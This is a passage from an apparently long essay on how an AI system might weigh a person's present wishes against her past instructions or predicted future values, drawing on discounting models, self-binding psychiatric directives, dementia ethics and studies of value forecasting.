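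If the believer values giving to his church at 6, for instance, he might distinguish the building fund from the food bank. He thinks that after reflection he would value one at 8 and the other at 4, but he does not know which. The average is still 6, but after reflection he can pick the one worth 8, for an expected gain of 2. Reflection also takes time. London and Mohseni show that if each further round of reflection brings a smaller gain, he should continue as long as the expected gain is at least the value of the time it takes. If three rounds would bring gains of 2, 1 and 0.5, and the time for each is worth 0.8, he should stop after the second, with a net gain of 1.4.

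Refinement can also reveal an option that does better on two values at once. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may find a way of telling the truth that is also the kindest thing to say, so she doesn't have to weigh one value against the other. London and Mohseni prove that this has a positive probability if the person's uncertainty allows for it, but the probability may be very small.

The theorem gives the believer a good reason to think about what he values in his religion before he pledges himself for life, but no reason to adopt the values that the AI predicts. London and Mohseni say that they model a more precise account of commitments a person already endorses, not transformed preferences. Their reflection principle also rules out expecting further thought to make an option look better or worse overall. A believer who values the pledge at 10 and expects reflection to lower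 that to −6 violates the principle, so the theorem does not apply to him.

He may estimate that reflection is worthwhile and could go either way, while the AI predicts that it will turn him against the pledge. If reflection does this by showing him that what he loved in the church was its care for the sick, he will have gained by his own standards. If he will simply come to value independence over obedience, his estimate of the benefit relied on an assumption about his future values that the AI knows is false, and the AI should not cite the theorem to encourage him to reflect.

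### Sorting the believer's forecast

A prediction that the believer will be an atheist by 25 could include all of these changes, and the rules treat them differently.

| Part of the predicted change | Should it affect his plans now? |
| --- | --- |
| Sound arguments make God seem less likely | Yes, in proportion to the chance that they are sound |
| He stops wanting to fund a seminary because he thinks its teaching false | Yes, through the change in belief |
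| He realises that he mainly valued the church's care for the sick | It is a reason to reflect before pledging |
| He forgets experiences that supported his faith | No |
| He absorbs his friends' opinions without new evidence | No |
| He comes to prize independence over obedience | The rules do not settle it |

The same distinction applies to the radical. Learning about the evictions would be a discovery. But if she will come to care more about order than equality, and no fact explains the change, neither reflection on beliefs nor the weaker rule for desires gives her a reason to keep the money. These principles don't show that her later values are worthless, but anyone who wants to give those values weight needs a separate argument, such as Pettigrew's case for a fair compromise between selves.

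Faith may also be a commitment, and a forecast then bears on it differently. Van Fraassen imagines proposing marriage to a woman who replies that she fully intends to marry him, and that 78% of such intentions lead to marriage when outside circumstances do not interfere. She may be sincere and the statistic may be accurate, but he wanted her to commit herself, and she answered as an observer of her own behaviour. A believer who has promised God to remain faithful can accept that most people like him lose their faith, and treat this as a warning about what it will take to keep his promise.

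## Whether values held under pain count

When severe pain makes the disciplined woman give in, she learns how bad the pain is, which she may have misjudged when she made the resolution, but she learns nothing about discipline. An AI deciding whether to heed her plea has to ask whether someone in that much pain is fit to judge, and also whether someone in no pain is.

She might give in because relief is close, or because pain changes what relief is worth to her, and the AI should respond differently in each case.

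### When relief is close

Hyperbolic discounting is a model of how people value things they have to wait for:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is what something is worth when it arrives, D is the delay, and k is how strongly the person discounts delay. Suppose k is 1, relief is worth 5, and keeping the resolution is worth 10, but its benefit comes three periods later than relief. When relief is five periods away, it is worth 5/6, or 0.83, and the resolution is worth 10/9, or 1.11, so she plans to hold out. When relief is at hand, it is worth 5 and the resolution only 10/4, or 2.5, so she gives in. The two are equal when relief is two periods away.

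The resolution is worth 10 to her and relief is worth 5 throughout; only the delays change. An AI that accepted this model should infer that her surrender is a lapse and that helping her hold out would serve her better.

Under exponential discounting, each period of delay reduces a good's value by the same fraction, so a preference between two goods never reverses just because both get closer. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that no other form of discounting has this property. People's preferences do reverse, however. In an experiment in *Motives of the Will* (1983), students and patients chose between prizes such as $50 after some delay and $100 after a longer one, and most changed their preference when the delay before the smaller prize changed. If preferences can reverse when only money is at stake, discounting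 probably also plays some part when people give in to pain.

### Inferring values from someone who gives in

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built hyperbolic discounting into a program that infers preferences from choices. The program models many possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how steeply they discount and how randomly they act. It then calculates how probable each one is, given the observed behaviour.

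Some of these possible people are naive and expect their later selves to rank the options as they do today. Others are sophisticated and know that they will be tempted. In one scenario, a woman sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. In another, she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program attributes the first walk to naive planning or very erratic behaviour, and can explain the detour as a precaution against temptation.

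If the first walker is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not so much more that she could walk past the doughnut shop. The same reasoning applies to the woman in pain. If k is 1 and relief is worth 5, she would plan to hold out only if the resolution were worth more than 7.5, and would give in only if it were worth less than 20. So even if giving in is a lapse, the AI should still infer from it an upper limit on how much she values discipline.

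Evans and colleagues also showed the program someone who chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, by the long route. The program put the probability that she preferred the café at 59%, whereas a version without time inconsistency concluded that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 human judges, 54% thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that people reason as the program does. A separate experiment with 120 people gives better support. They had already seen the walker go to the café twice, and they rated temptation as the best explanation for her stop at the doughnut shop. People who had not seen those earlier visits more often thought that she held a false belief or simply liked that shop.

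The woman's history therefore matters, because if she has kept her resolutions for years, her pleas are more likely to be a lapse. Written instructions to ignore those pleas are evidence of the same kind as the detour. But a precaution shows only what she wanted when she took it. Someone in agony might also take a precaution against her calm self, by making her doctor promise never to let her refuse morphine again.

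Evans and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested the program against human judgement and that researchers need other standards. Their restaurants also had fixed values, so the tests did not cover the possibility that a doughnut might be worth more to someone standing outside the shop.

Later work has clarified the modelling choices but not removed them. *Partial Identifiability* describes an agent deciding whether to buy a gym membership. Before it buys anything, it values going home at 0, buying a membership and then going home at −1, and buying one and exercising at 1. Once it has joined, it would rather go home than exercise. A naive agent joins and goes home, a sophisticated one never joins, and a resolute one joins and exercises anyway. All three discount hyperbolically, so an AI must decide which of them the person resembles before it can infer what she values.

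*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses AI systems that owe a duty to the person they serve. It treats time inconsistency as an obstacle to learning someone's "true" objective, and suggests that an adviser could helpfully correct it. That seems right for a person who keeps joining gyms she never visits. But correcting the woman in pain would mean assuming that her ranking when calm is the true one, which is the point in dispute.

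### When pain changes what relief is worth

In a model of state-dependent valuation, how much something is worth to a person depends on her state. Relief might be worth 5 to the woman when she is comfortable and 15 when she is in agony, while the resolution is worth 10 in both states. In this model, she gives in because relief matters more to her at that moment, so the AI should infer that stopping the treatment serves her. Her choice is no more a weakness than drinking water when thirsty, since water is also worth more to a person in that state.

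One way to tell the models apart is to ask her, while she is in pain, about relief that can't arrive for some time. If nearness is the cause, she should go back to wanting to hold out, as she did when relief was five periods away. If pain is the cause, she should keep asking for relief however long it takes. The test is cruel if it involves withholding a painkiller, because the delay does the most harm to someone for whom relief is worth 15.

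Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked a small group of women at four times how they felt about anaesthesia during childbirth. About a month before the birth, and again in early labour, they generally preferred to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour, their preferences shifted sharply towards avoiding pain, and a month after the birth their preferences had shifted back.

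Christensen-Szalanski explained this by discounting. The economist George Loewenstein disagreed in *Out of Control* (1996). If discounting were the cause, he argued, some women should have changed their minds as labour approached, but they did so only once they were in pain. Women who had given birth before changed their minds too.

The timing supports Loewenstein, though less decisively than it seems to. In the numerical example, the woman always switches less than three periods before relief, however steeply she discounts, because the reward for keeping her resolution comes three periods after relief would. If the reward for going without anaesthesia comes within hours of the birth, discounting could also lead a woman to change her mind only in the last few hours. Both causes may well have contributed.

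The shift back a month later isn't necessarily regret, since a woman can be glad she had anaesthesia and still hope to avoid it next time. By then the women were also comfortable again, so they may have been judging the pain as poorly as they did before labour began.

### What people get wrong when they are comfortable

Loewenstein calls this kind of misjudgement the hot-cold empathy gap. He told the Kellogg School of Management that people in one state, such as hunger, anger or pain, "cannot appreciate or predict another one". The gap runs in both directions, so someone in agony may be equally unable to imagine caring about a resolution.

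In *What Constitutes Torture?* (2011), Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loewenstein tested the effect on judgements about interrogation. In four experiments, people feeling a mild version of the pain that a method causes were more likely than others to call the method torture, or unethical. In one experiment, some volunteers judged the use of cold while keeping an arm in iced water. Others had put an arm in the water a few minutes earlier and no longer felt the cold, and their judgements were much like those of people who had never done it.

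Such a difference could arise because people in pain exaggerate how bad it is or because comfortable people underrate it. The fourth experiment pointed to underrating. In a separate article on torture law, McDonnell, Nordgren and Loewenstein argued that the law defines torture too narrowly because the people who assess interrogation methods are rarely in pain when they do so.

This challenges the assumption that the calm woman should decide. She is choosing how much pain she must bear, and people in her position tend to underestimate it. An AI that strictly enforced her instructions might be holding her to a mistake about how bad the pain would be. However, the experiments used mild cold, which is much less painful than an hour of agony, and they do not show that people in severe pain can weigh it fairly against other things.

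The woman seems to judge different matters better in each state. She knows how bad the pain is while she feels it, but she is better able to consider what the resolution means to her, and how she will feel about it next year, when she is calm. The AI could therefore take the value of the resolution from her calm answers and the badness of the pain from her reports during treatment. With the numbers above, it would compare 10 with 15 and stop the treatment. The difficulty is putting the two answers on one scale, which Pettigrew's weighted sum also requires. A woman in agony might say that relief is worth a thousand resolutions, and the AI would have to decide how literally to take her.

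### Asking in advance to be overruled

Medicine has rules for some of these conflicts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains, doctors must defer to patients who have the mental capacity to make the decision in question. People who expect to lose that capacity can leave instructions in an advance directive.

Self-binding directives, also called Ulysses contracts after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang, go further. A person with bipolar disorder can consent while well to compulsory treatment that she expects to refuse during a manic episode. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* notes that she cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which she wrote it. Alice's request that her AI refuse her later orders for fast food has the same structure, with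 much less at stake.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a British survey of 932 people who reported a bipolar diagnosis, 77% of whom thought self-binding was a good idea. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 463 were in favour, and 411 of those said their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Another 65 rejected the idea, and 26 of them said their thinking when unwell was valid.

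Of the respondents who gave reasons, 62% had been in hospital at least once, so they know both states from experience and their answers are much more informative than the guesses of someone who has never been ill. But only 5.6% of the people who were sent the survey completed it, and the question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Respondents were also presumably well enough to fill in a questionnaire, so the survey mostly records what people want when they are well.

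The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding since 2008, although few people have completed a directive. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven people who had a directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. Most of the patients and professionals thought the main benefit was greater autonomy. One patient said she never becomes dangerous enough for ordinary compulsory admission, so without the directive nobody could have stepped in early. Participants found it hard to decide when a directive should take effect. The patients had all chosen to bind themselves, so the study did not include people who had considered it and refused.

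Doctors who act early, however, may overrule a person who still has capacity. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* opposes binding patients who will most likely be legally competent when they resist. People in severe pain may also be competent. A woman in labour can usually understand what an epidural does and ask for one, and doctors don't treat her as incompetent because she had hoped to do without one.

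Directives may help mainly in ways that don't overrule anyone. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, ran a randomised trial in France with 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder. One group could write ordinary directives, recording their preferences and early signs of relapse, with help from people who had been mentally ill themselves. Over the next year, hospitals compulsorily admitted 27.0% of that group and 39.9% of the control group.

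In the directive group, 107 people completed a directive, but only 29 of them used it in a crisis. Hospital admission rates were similar, at 35.7% in the directive group and 39.9% in the control group. Everyone admitted from the control group had at least one compulsory admission, while 17 people in the directive group had only voluntary ones. Planning ahead seems to have made some patients more willing to accept help when they needed it. For the woman facing treatment, the counterpart would be an AI that reminds her of her reasons during the pain and leaves the decision to her.

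### What patients say afterwards

People often defend overruling someone by predicting that she will be grateful later. Recent studies of compulsory treatment, which include patients who did not ask for it in advance, find that some patients are grateful afterward but many are not.

- At two South African hospitals, *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* found that two thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed to be there. Only a little over a third were pleased about it.
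- Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia at discharge. None thought the admission had been entirely necessary, and they described themselves at the time as angry, stressed or perfectly well.
- In Berlin, Wullschleger, Vandamme and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between perceived coercion and perceived justification of coercive measures*, asked 97 patients why staff had restrained, secluded or forcibly medicated them. On a scale from 1 to 4, an urgent need for treatment averaged 2.45 and staff incompetence averaged 2.44.
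- *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026) found that many patients who had disliked inpatient or involuntary care later acknowledged that it was necessary, especially for getting them to a healthier weight.

The South African figures show that patients can agree they needed treatment without welcoming what happened to them. They can still resent being forced. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a review of interview studies, likewise found that some patients saw the restrictions as protection and others saw them as a violation of their autonomy.

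A psychiatrist might reply that the Danish patients were still too ill to see what they had needed, and that may be true of some of them. But if an AI counted later agreement with the treatment as a sign of recovery and later disagreement as a sign of continuing illness, no patient could show that the AI had been wrong to overrule her. The AI needs evidence of recovery that doesn't depend on the patient's opinion of the treatment.

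### When nobody returns to judge

After a manic episode ends, a person can say which of her wishes she stands by, but severe dementia does not end in this way. Ronald Dworkin discussed this difference in *Life's Dominion* (1993) through Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in no particular order and seemed remarkably happy. Suppose that years earlier she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she became demented, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

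Dworkin thought Margo's doctors should follow her directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, from critical interests, which concern whether a person's life goes well by her own standards. As *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives* explains, he generally ranked critical interests higher. Margo can still enjoy things, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so the view she formed earlier still applies.

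Dworkin contrasted the disciplined woman with a Jehovah's Witness who signs a refusal of blood transfusions and tells his doctors to ignore any later plea. Dworkin thought the doctors should give the man blood if he is competent when he begs for it, because he has made a new decision. If he is temporarily deranged, his earlier refusal still holds. On this account, the woman's plea counts if she can still decide for herself while in pain, however firmly she bound herself beforehand.

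The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser rejects Dworkin's conclusion about Margo. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argued that doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten the death of patients who can still enjoy their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) added that healthy people are poor judges of such a life because they often overestimate how much illness and injury will harm their well-being, and patients adapt better than expected. Many patients will also have forgotten the values behind their directives.

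Comfortable people thus seem to make opposite mistakes about the two conditions. They underestimate how bad severe pain is while it lasts, and they overestimate how miserable a lasting disability is. An AI has to know which way people usually err about the condition in question, because trusting calm judgements a little less won't correct both mistakes. Correcting the error weakens the earlier instructions both for Margo and for the woman in pain.

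The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* defends the earlier self with an argument from the legal scholar Nancy Rhoden. Rhoden held that considering only what a patient with dementia wants now treats her as if she had never been competent. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, looks for a test that doesn't automatically favour either self, and asks which wishes are authentically the patient's own.

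Rhoden's argument shows that Margo's directive should count for something, but not that it should outweigh a life she enjoys. Her old wishes seem strongest where following them does her no harm she can now feel, such as how her family spends her money or who may see her private letters, and weakest where following them would take away something she visibly values. Refusing antibiotics to a cheerful woman is the hardest case for Dworkin, and Dresser seems right about it. If Margo were frightened and in constant distress, her directive and her present interests might support the same decision.

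### Four tests

People commonly use four tests to decide whether a person in a state such as pain is fit to judge: whether the change in her values reverses, whether she disowns it afterwards, whether she foresaw it, and whether she knew what it would be like.

| Test | Labour pain | Manic episode | Severe dementia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the change reverse? | Yes, within about a month | Usually | No |
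| Does she disown it afterwards? | Not clearly | Some people do | Nobody can ask her |
| Did she foresee it? | Often not | Often, after earlier episodes | She may foresee the illness but not being content |
| Did she know what it would be like? | Hardly, and experience may not help much | Often, after earlier episodes | No |

If a person's wish reverses when her state changes, the wish depends on her state, but the reversal doesn't show which state's wishes to trust. The disciplined woman wants to hold out until the pain starts, then wants relief until it stops. Siding with whichever state lasts longer would not always favor the pain-free one, because someone with chronic pain may spend most of her life in pain. Nor is it obvious that her rare good days are the ones to trust.

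Her disowning the values afterwards is better evidence, because she then has some memory of both states. But she is still judging from comfort, and the volunteers who had just taken an arm out of iced water suggest that the memory of pain quickly loses its force. Her judgement also comes too late to guide the decision, unless the same thing has happened before. Pettigrew's Bill, who calls for a priest in terror on his deathbed, will never be able to say whether he stands by the request.

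Foresight lets her leave the AI instructions it would otherwise lack. But she can foresee that she will beg for relief and still have no idea what that will be like. Her instructions have much more authority if she does know, and the labour study suggests that even past experience may not be enough to give her that knowledge.

Self-binding is most convincing when someone has been through the state, come out of it, and still wants others to overrule her next time. Many of the people in the bipolar survey could meet that standard. The disciplined woman can't meet it before her first treatment, but she may be able to later if there are several sessions. For the first session, the AI could help her write instructions that she can revoke, and record what she says during the pain. Some days later, it could show her the record and ask what she wants for the next session. If she again asks it to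 ignore her pleas, it has a much better reason to help her hold out, and she can limit how long it does so.

Some people go through the experience only once, as with a single operation or a death. The AI should then give more weight to a competent plea for relief, because the person's earlier instructions against it rest on a guess about pain, which people tend to underestimate when they are comfortable. It should be slower to yield if stopping treatment would also make the person lose something they cannot recover, such as a cure, and should first look for pain relief that lets the treatment continue.

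## How well a person's future values can be predicted

An AI that is 90% sure the radical will be a conservative at 50 might advise her to wait before giving her money away. The 90% figure is only an illustration, and it is an empirical question whether anyone could justify a figure like it. The radical herself is the obvious person to ask first.

### What people expect of themselves

Adults of all ages tend to think that they have changed a good deal and will now change much less. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) gave this belief its name. In the paper's study of values, 2,717 people aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The predictions of 30-year-olds cover the same decade of life as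 the memories of 40-year-olds, so the researchers could compare the two. People predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over 50. By the study's standardised measure, it was about three times as large for values as for personality.

The memories could be wrong instead of the predictions. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality using a separate group of 3,808 Americans who had completed a questionnaire twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, this group scored 0.52. People's memories scored 0.51 and their predictions 0.65, which suggests that the memories were about right and that people predicted too little change. But Jarrett (2013) pointed out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the researchers did not run this check for values.

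Jarrett also noted that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman is certain that tradition will become either two points more or two points less important to her, and thinks both equally likely. Her best single prediction is her present rating, so she will seem to expect no change. Anyone who follows Arntzenius's rule for desires, on which present desires should equal the average of expected later ones, would also predict their present rating. Quoidbach and colleagues partly met this objection by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change. Predicted change was again lower than reported change, though this question was not specifically about values.

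In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) asked 155 American students to rate their personality and values and to predict their ratings a year later. They also followed another 203 students for four months around their graduation. Averaged over all the measures, the students changed more than they had predicted and more than they later remembered. They were especially bad at foreseeing decline. Students whose personality ratings fell over the first year, by about 12 points out of 100, had on average predicted a rise of nearly 4. The results for values were similar, and a decline in those ratings meant that the things a student valued came to matter less to them.

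Some of the measured change may be noise. Predicted change is calculated from two ratings made in one sitting, but actual change is calculated from ratings made months apart, and people seldom complete a questionnaire exactly the same way twice. A ten-item personality test was the one measure that did not fit the general pattern. It was also the more reliable of the two personality tests when Molouki and colleagues had people retake them after two weeks.

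The illusion may not be universal either. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British and Chinese participants expected their values to change by almost the same amount over the next ten years (1.09 and 1.10 points), but the British remembered more change over the past ten years (1.61 points, compared with 1.18 for the Chinese). The larger British gap between remembered and expected change therefore came from what people remembered, and without a record of their earlier values, nobody can tell which group remembered more accurately.

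The evidence that people underestimate how much they will change is fairly good for personality and weaker for values. It still gives an AI reason not to rely much on the believer's confidence that he will keep his faith.

### Experiences that nobody can imagine beforehand

L. A. Paul argues that even someone who forecasts her own life carefully would fail to predict how a transformative experience, such as becoming a parent, would change her. The experience changes what she cares about and teaches her what it is like, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she could not have learned without having it.

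In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagined a single chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and relatives have all become vampires, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. You cannot imagine being one, so you cannot work out how much you would value it. *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul, 2019) explains that the usual way of making a decision needs this value, which is missing. *Transformative Choice* applies the argument to parenthood and argues that nobody can rationally choose to become a parent based on what they think it would be like for them.

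*Expecting the Unexpected* replies that people have partial knowledge of new experiences because these resemble familiar ones. That knowledge is often enough for them to estimate how likely they are to find a new experience good or bad. Someone who has spent months looking after a baby nephew does not know what it is like to be a parent, but she can rule out some of what a person with no such experience might imagine.

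The reply concerns how a person can judge an experience in advance. An AI that only has to predict her later values does not need to know what the experience is like. The vampire case is easy to forecast, because everyone who has become a vampire is delighted, and you very probably would be too. Deciding how much that delight should count is still hard, as it is with Elsa's love of jazz. Paul's argument therefore limits what people can learn by introspection and what a forecast can settle, but not how accurate an outside forecast can be.

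An outside forecast can also go wrong, because it depends on finding people who are enough like the person in question. If only people who already liked the night became vampires, their delight would be weaker evidence that someone who loves the beach would enjoy being one. The believer's AI would face this problem if the religious students who chose big-city universities in the past were already less devout than he is.

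### What a trend says about one person

Values change over long periods. The psychologist Lowell Kelly questioned engaged couples in the 1930s and again twenty years later. Replication Index's *Personality Over Time* (2021) reports that their values were not perfectly stable. A study that questions the same people repeatedly is called a panel.

A group's average can stay the same while the people in it change. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) combined eight panel studies of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. They estimated the average level of 32 characteristics at each age from 15 to 90, and tried to separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. Of these averages, the importance of religion changed least. Its rises and falls between 15 and 90 added up to just under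 one standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ from the average. Religion was about a third of a standard deviation more important at 90 than at 15, and people attended church about equally often at both ages.

Getting older does not seem to make people lose their faith on average, but these averages would look the same if half the believers lost their faith and an equal number of other people found one. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, made the same point about life satisfaction, in reply to critics who had found that its average hardly changed. They compared people to the lifts in a skyscraper, whose average height stays much the same while each lift goes up and down.

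The percentage of people who hold a view can stay the same even if many individuals change their minds. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) gives General Social Survey figures in which 29% of Americans placed themselves on the liberal side of a political scale in both 2010 and 2024. The survey questions different people each time, but suppose it had followed the same 1,000. All 290 liberals might have kept their views, or all 290 might have stopped being liberals while 290 of the other 710 became liberals. The chance that a particular liberal changed is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

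Even a clear trend across a group does not show how each person's values changed. Suppose that of 1,000 people aged 22, 200 are radicals, 500 are centrists and 300 are conservatives. By age 50, 400 are conservatives, a rise of ten percentage points. Different combinations of individual changes could produce that rise.

| | First history | Second history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservatives at 22 | 300 | 300 |
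| Radicals who become conservatives | 10 | 100 |
| Centrists who become conservatives | 120 | 60 |
| Conservatives who change their minds | 30 | 60 |
| Conservatives at 50 | 400 | 400 |
| A radical's chance of becoming a conservative | 5% | 50% |

A panel could show which history is true. Suppose it shows that 15% of radicals become conservatives. An AI can then improve on this base rate with what it knows about the woman. Suppose certain signs, such as choice of career and friends, appear in 80% of the radicals who later become conservatives and in 20% of those who don't. Of 1,000 radicals, 120 of the 150 who will change show the signs, as do 170 of the 850 who won't. If she shows them, her chance of becoming a conservative is 120 out of 290, or 41%.

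To reach 90% from the same base rate, the AI would need signs that are 51 times as common among radicals who change as among those who don't. If 80% of those who change showed these signs, fewer than 1.6% of those who don't could show them. What she should do depends on the probability. In the earlier example, with outcomes scored by her later values, giving the money was best at 15%, lending it at 41% and waiting at 90%.

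### When a changed answer is not a changed value

To learn how people's values change, an AI must first estimate how much their answers vary when their values stay the same. Suppose 100 people have fixed views on a yes-or-no question, but each misreports their view one time in ten through haste or inattention. If they answer the question twice, about 18 of them will give two different answers even though their views haven't changed.

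In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) examined this using decisions about kidney transplants. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked who should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited, how many years they stood to gain and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 pairs. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order and layout so that people would not recognise them. They analysed the answers of 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, over up to two weeks.

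On average, people changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They were less consistent when they found the choice difficult, took more features into account or, to a lesser extent, thought for longer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. But noise would also cause more changes on difficult pairs, because someone who is almost indifferent between two patients could easily choose either.

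Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. The models from two sessions agreed slightly less often when the sessions were further apart. The researchers then divided people into four groups, according to whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median.

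| Answers | Fitted model | People | What happened | Possible explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the most important features | Learning what matters to them, or fatigue |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but began with more complex models | Learning what matters to them, or fatigue |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Went on weighing many features | Views not yet formed, or a preference for judging each case in detail |
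| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept changing the weights of the features | Noise, or treating each case separately |

The first two groups look most like people who are learning. Someone who begins by weighing everything may discover after a hundred cases that she mainly cares about years of life gained. But a tired person would also start to consider fewer things, so her choices alone do not show whether she has learned something or is tired. An AI should follow her later choices if she has learned something and her earlier ones if she is tired.

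The fourth group's results look most like noise, especially as its members answered faster than the third group. Their weights may have changed less than they appear to have. Each model is based on only 60 choices, so erratic answers would produce different weights in each session even if the person's values were constant. The measure of change also adds up the differences from one session to the next, so it can only rise over time.

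Instability made people harder to predict. Models trained on some of a person's answers and tested on others had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the fourth group than for the first. A version of GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on everyone's answers together. Its gap was only 5 points, but it made more errors for every group. Some error is unavoidable. If someone gives her usual answer to a question only 80% of the time, no model can reliably predict more than 80% of her answers to it.

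However, constant noise would not make a model less accurate over time. In three of the four tests, errors for the fourth group rose with the number of questions since training, so something about these people was changing, even if it was only their attention. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. If an AI asked someone why she now favours the younger patient, her answer could help show whether she was bored or had considered something she previously overlooked, such as the children.

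In the study, members of the public answered questions about hypothetical cases over two weeks. It provides little evidence about how moral views change over decades, but it shows that a forecaster who counts every changed answer as a change of values will greatly overestimate how often values change.

### Forecasting values by machine

Ghenis proposed treating the question of which values an AI should follow as partly a forecasting problem. He argued that if language models can predict how human values will change, those predictions could help set an AI's aims, and researchers can check the predictions against later surveys.

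Ghenis reports a test in which a version of GPT-3.5 used data up to 2010 to predict Americans' answers to 16 survey questions in 2024. Its predictions were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a prediction of no change since 2010. Ghenis says the model predicted the right direction for 15 of the questions, although the table of results shows 14. The model also tended to predict too little change.

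The model's training data ran to September 2021, so this was not really a fourteen-year forecast. As Ghenis acknowledges, the data might already have contained much of what happened after 2010. Answers to all the questions had also changed somewhat in the past, which may have made the model look better when compared with an assumption of no change.

A fairer test used GPT-4o, whose training ended before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024 and gave a range of 66% to 72%, which was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the answer. The actual figure was about 55%. Simply repeating the 2021 figure would have halved the error. The model's range for support for legal marijuana also missed the result, though only narrowly. (GPT-4o was already an old model when Ghenis's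 preprint appeared in February 2026, and newer ones may do better.)

Ghenis had to explain the reversal after the fact. He suggests that it may be a temporary effect of a polarised election year, or partly the result of the survey's move from interviews to web questionnaires. The move online cannot account for most of the drop, because the survey was already mainly online in 2022, when the figure was 61%. Other polls also showed declines. Gallup's figure for moral acceptance fell from 71% to 64% in a year, though Downey (2023), in *Backlash of Homophobia?*, doubted that this was a long-term reversal. But the Survey Center on American Life (2026) cites research that found acceptance of LGBTQ people had peaked in 2020. The decline therefore looks real, though nobody yet knows how long it will last.

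Ghenis concludes that what matters is what people would think after long reflection, with good information and no material scarcity, rather than what they will think in a particular year. This replaces forecasting with idealising and gives up the main advantage he claimed for forecasting, that later surveys can check it. If a further rise in acceptance counts as the real trend and a fall counts as noise, no survey could show that the forecast was wrong.

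Ghenis points out that 67% of the richest quarter of Americans accept same-sex relations, compared with 43% of the poorest quarter, as evidence of what people would think without scarcity. But the two groups also differ in education and where they live, and he accepts that the comparison does not show that having more money changes people's views. He also opposes using forecasts to override people's stated preferences without a democratic mandate.

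None of these survey forecasts is about a particular person. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) comes closer, with an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is useful evidence about what people want now, but the experiment does not test whether the model can predict whose preferences will change.

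Another approach is to detect changes as they happen. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained software agents to revise their priorities when circumstances changed. For example, an agent queuing for food had to balance fairness against the risk of running out of energy. The agents did better after these changes than agents with fixed priorities. However, the goals were simulated and the environments were simple. Even an AI that promptly noticed a person's new values would not help someone decide today whether to make a lifelong pledge.

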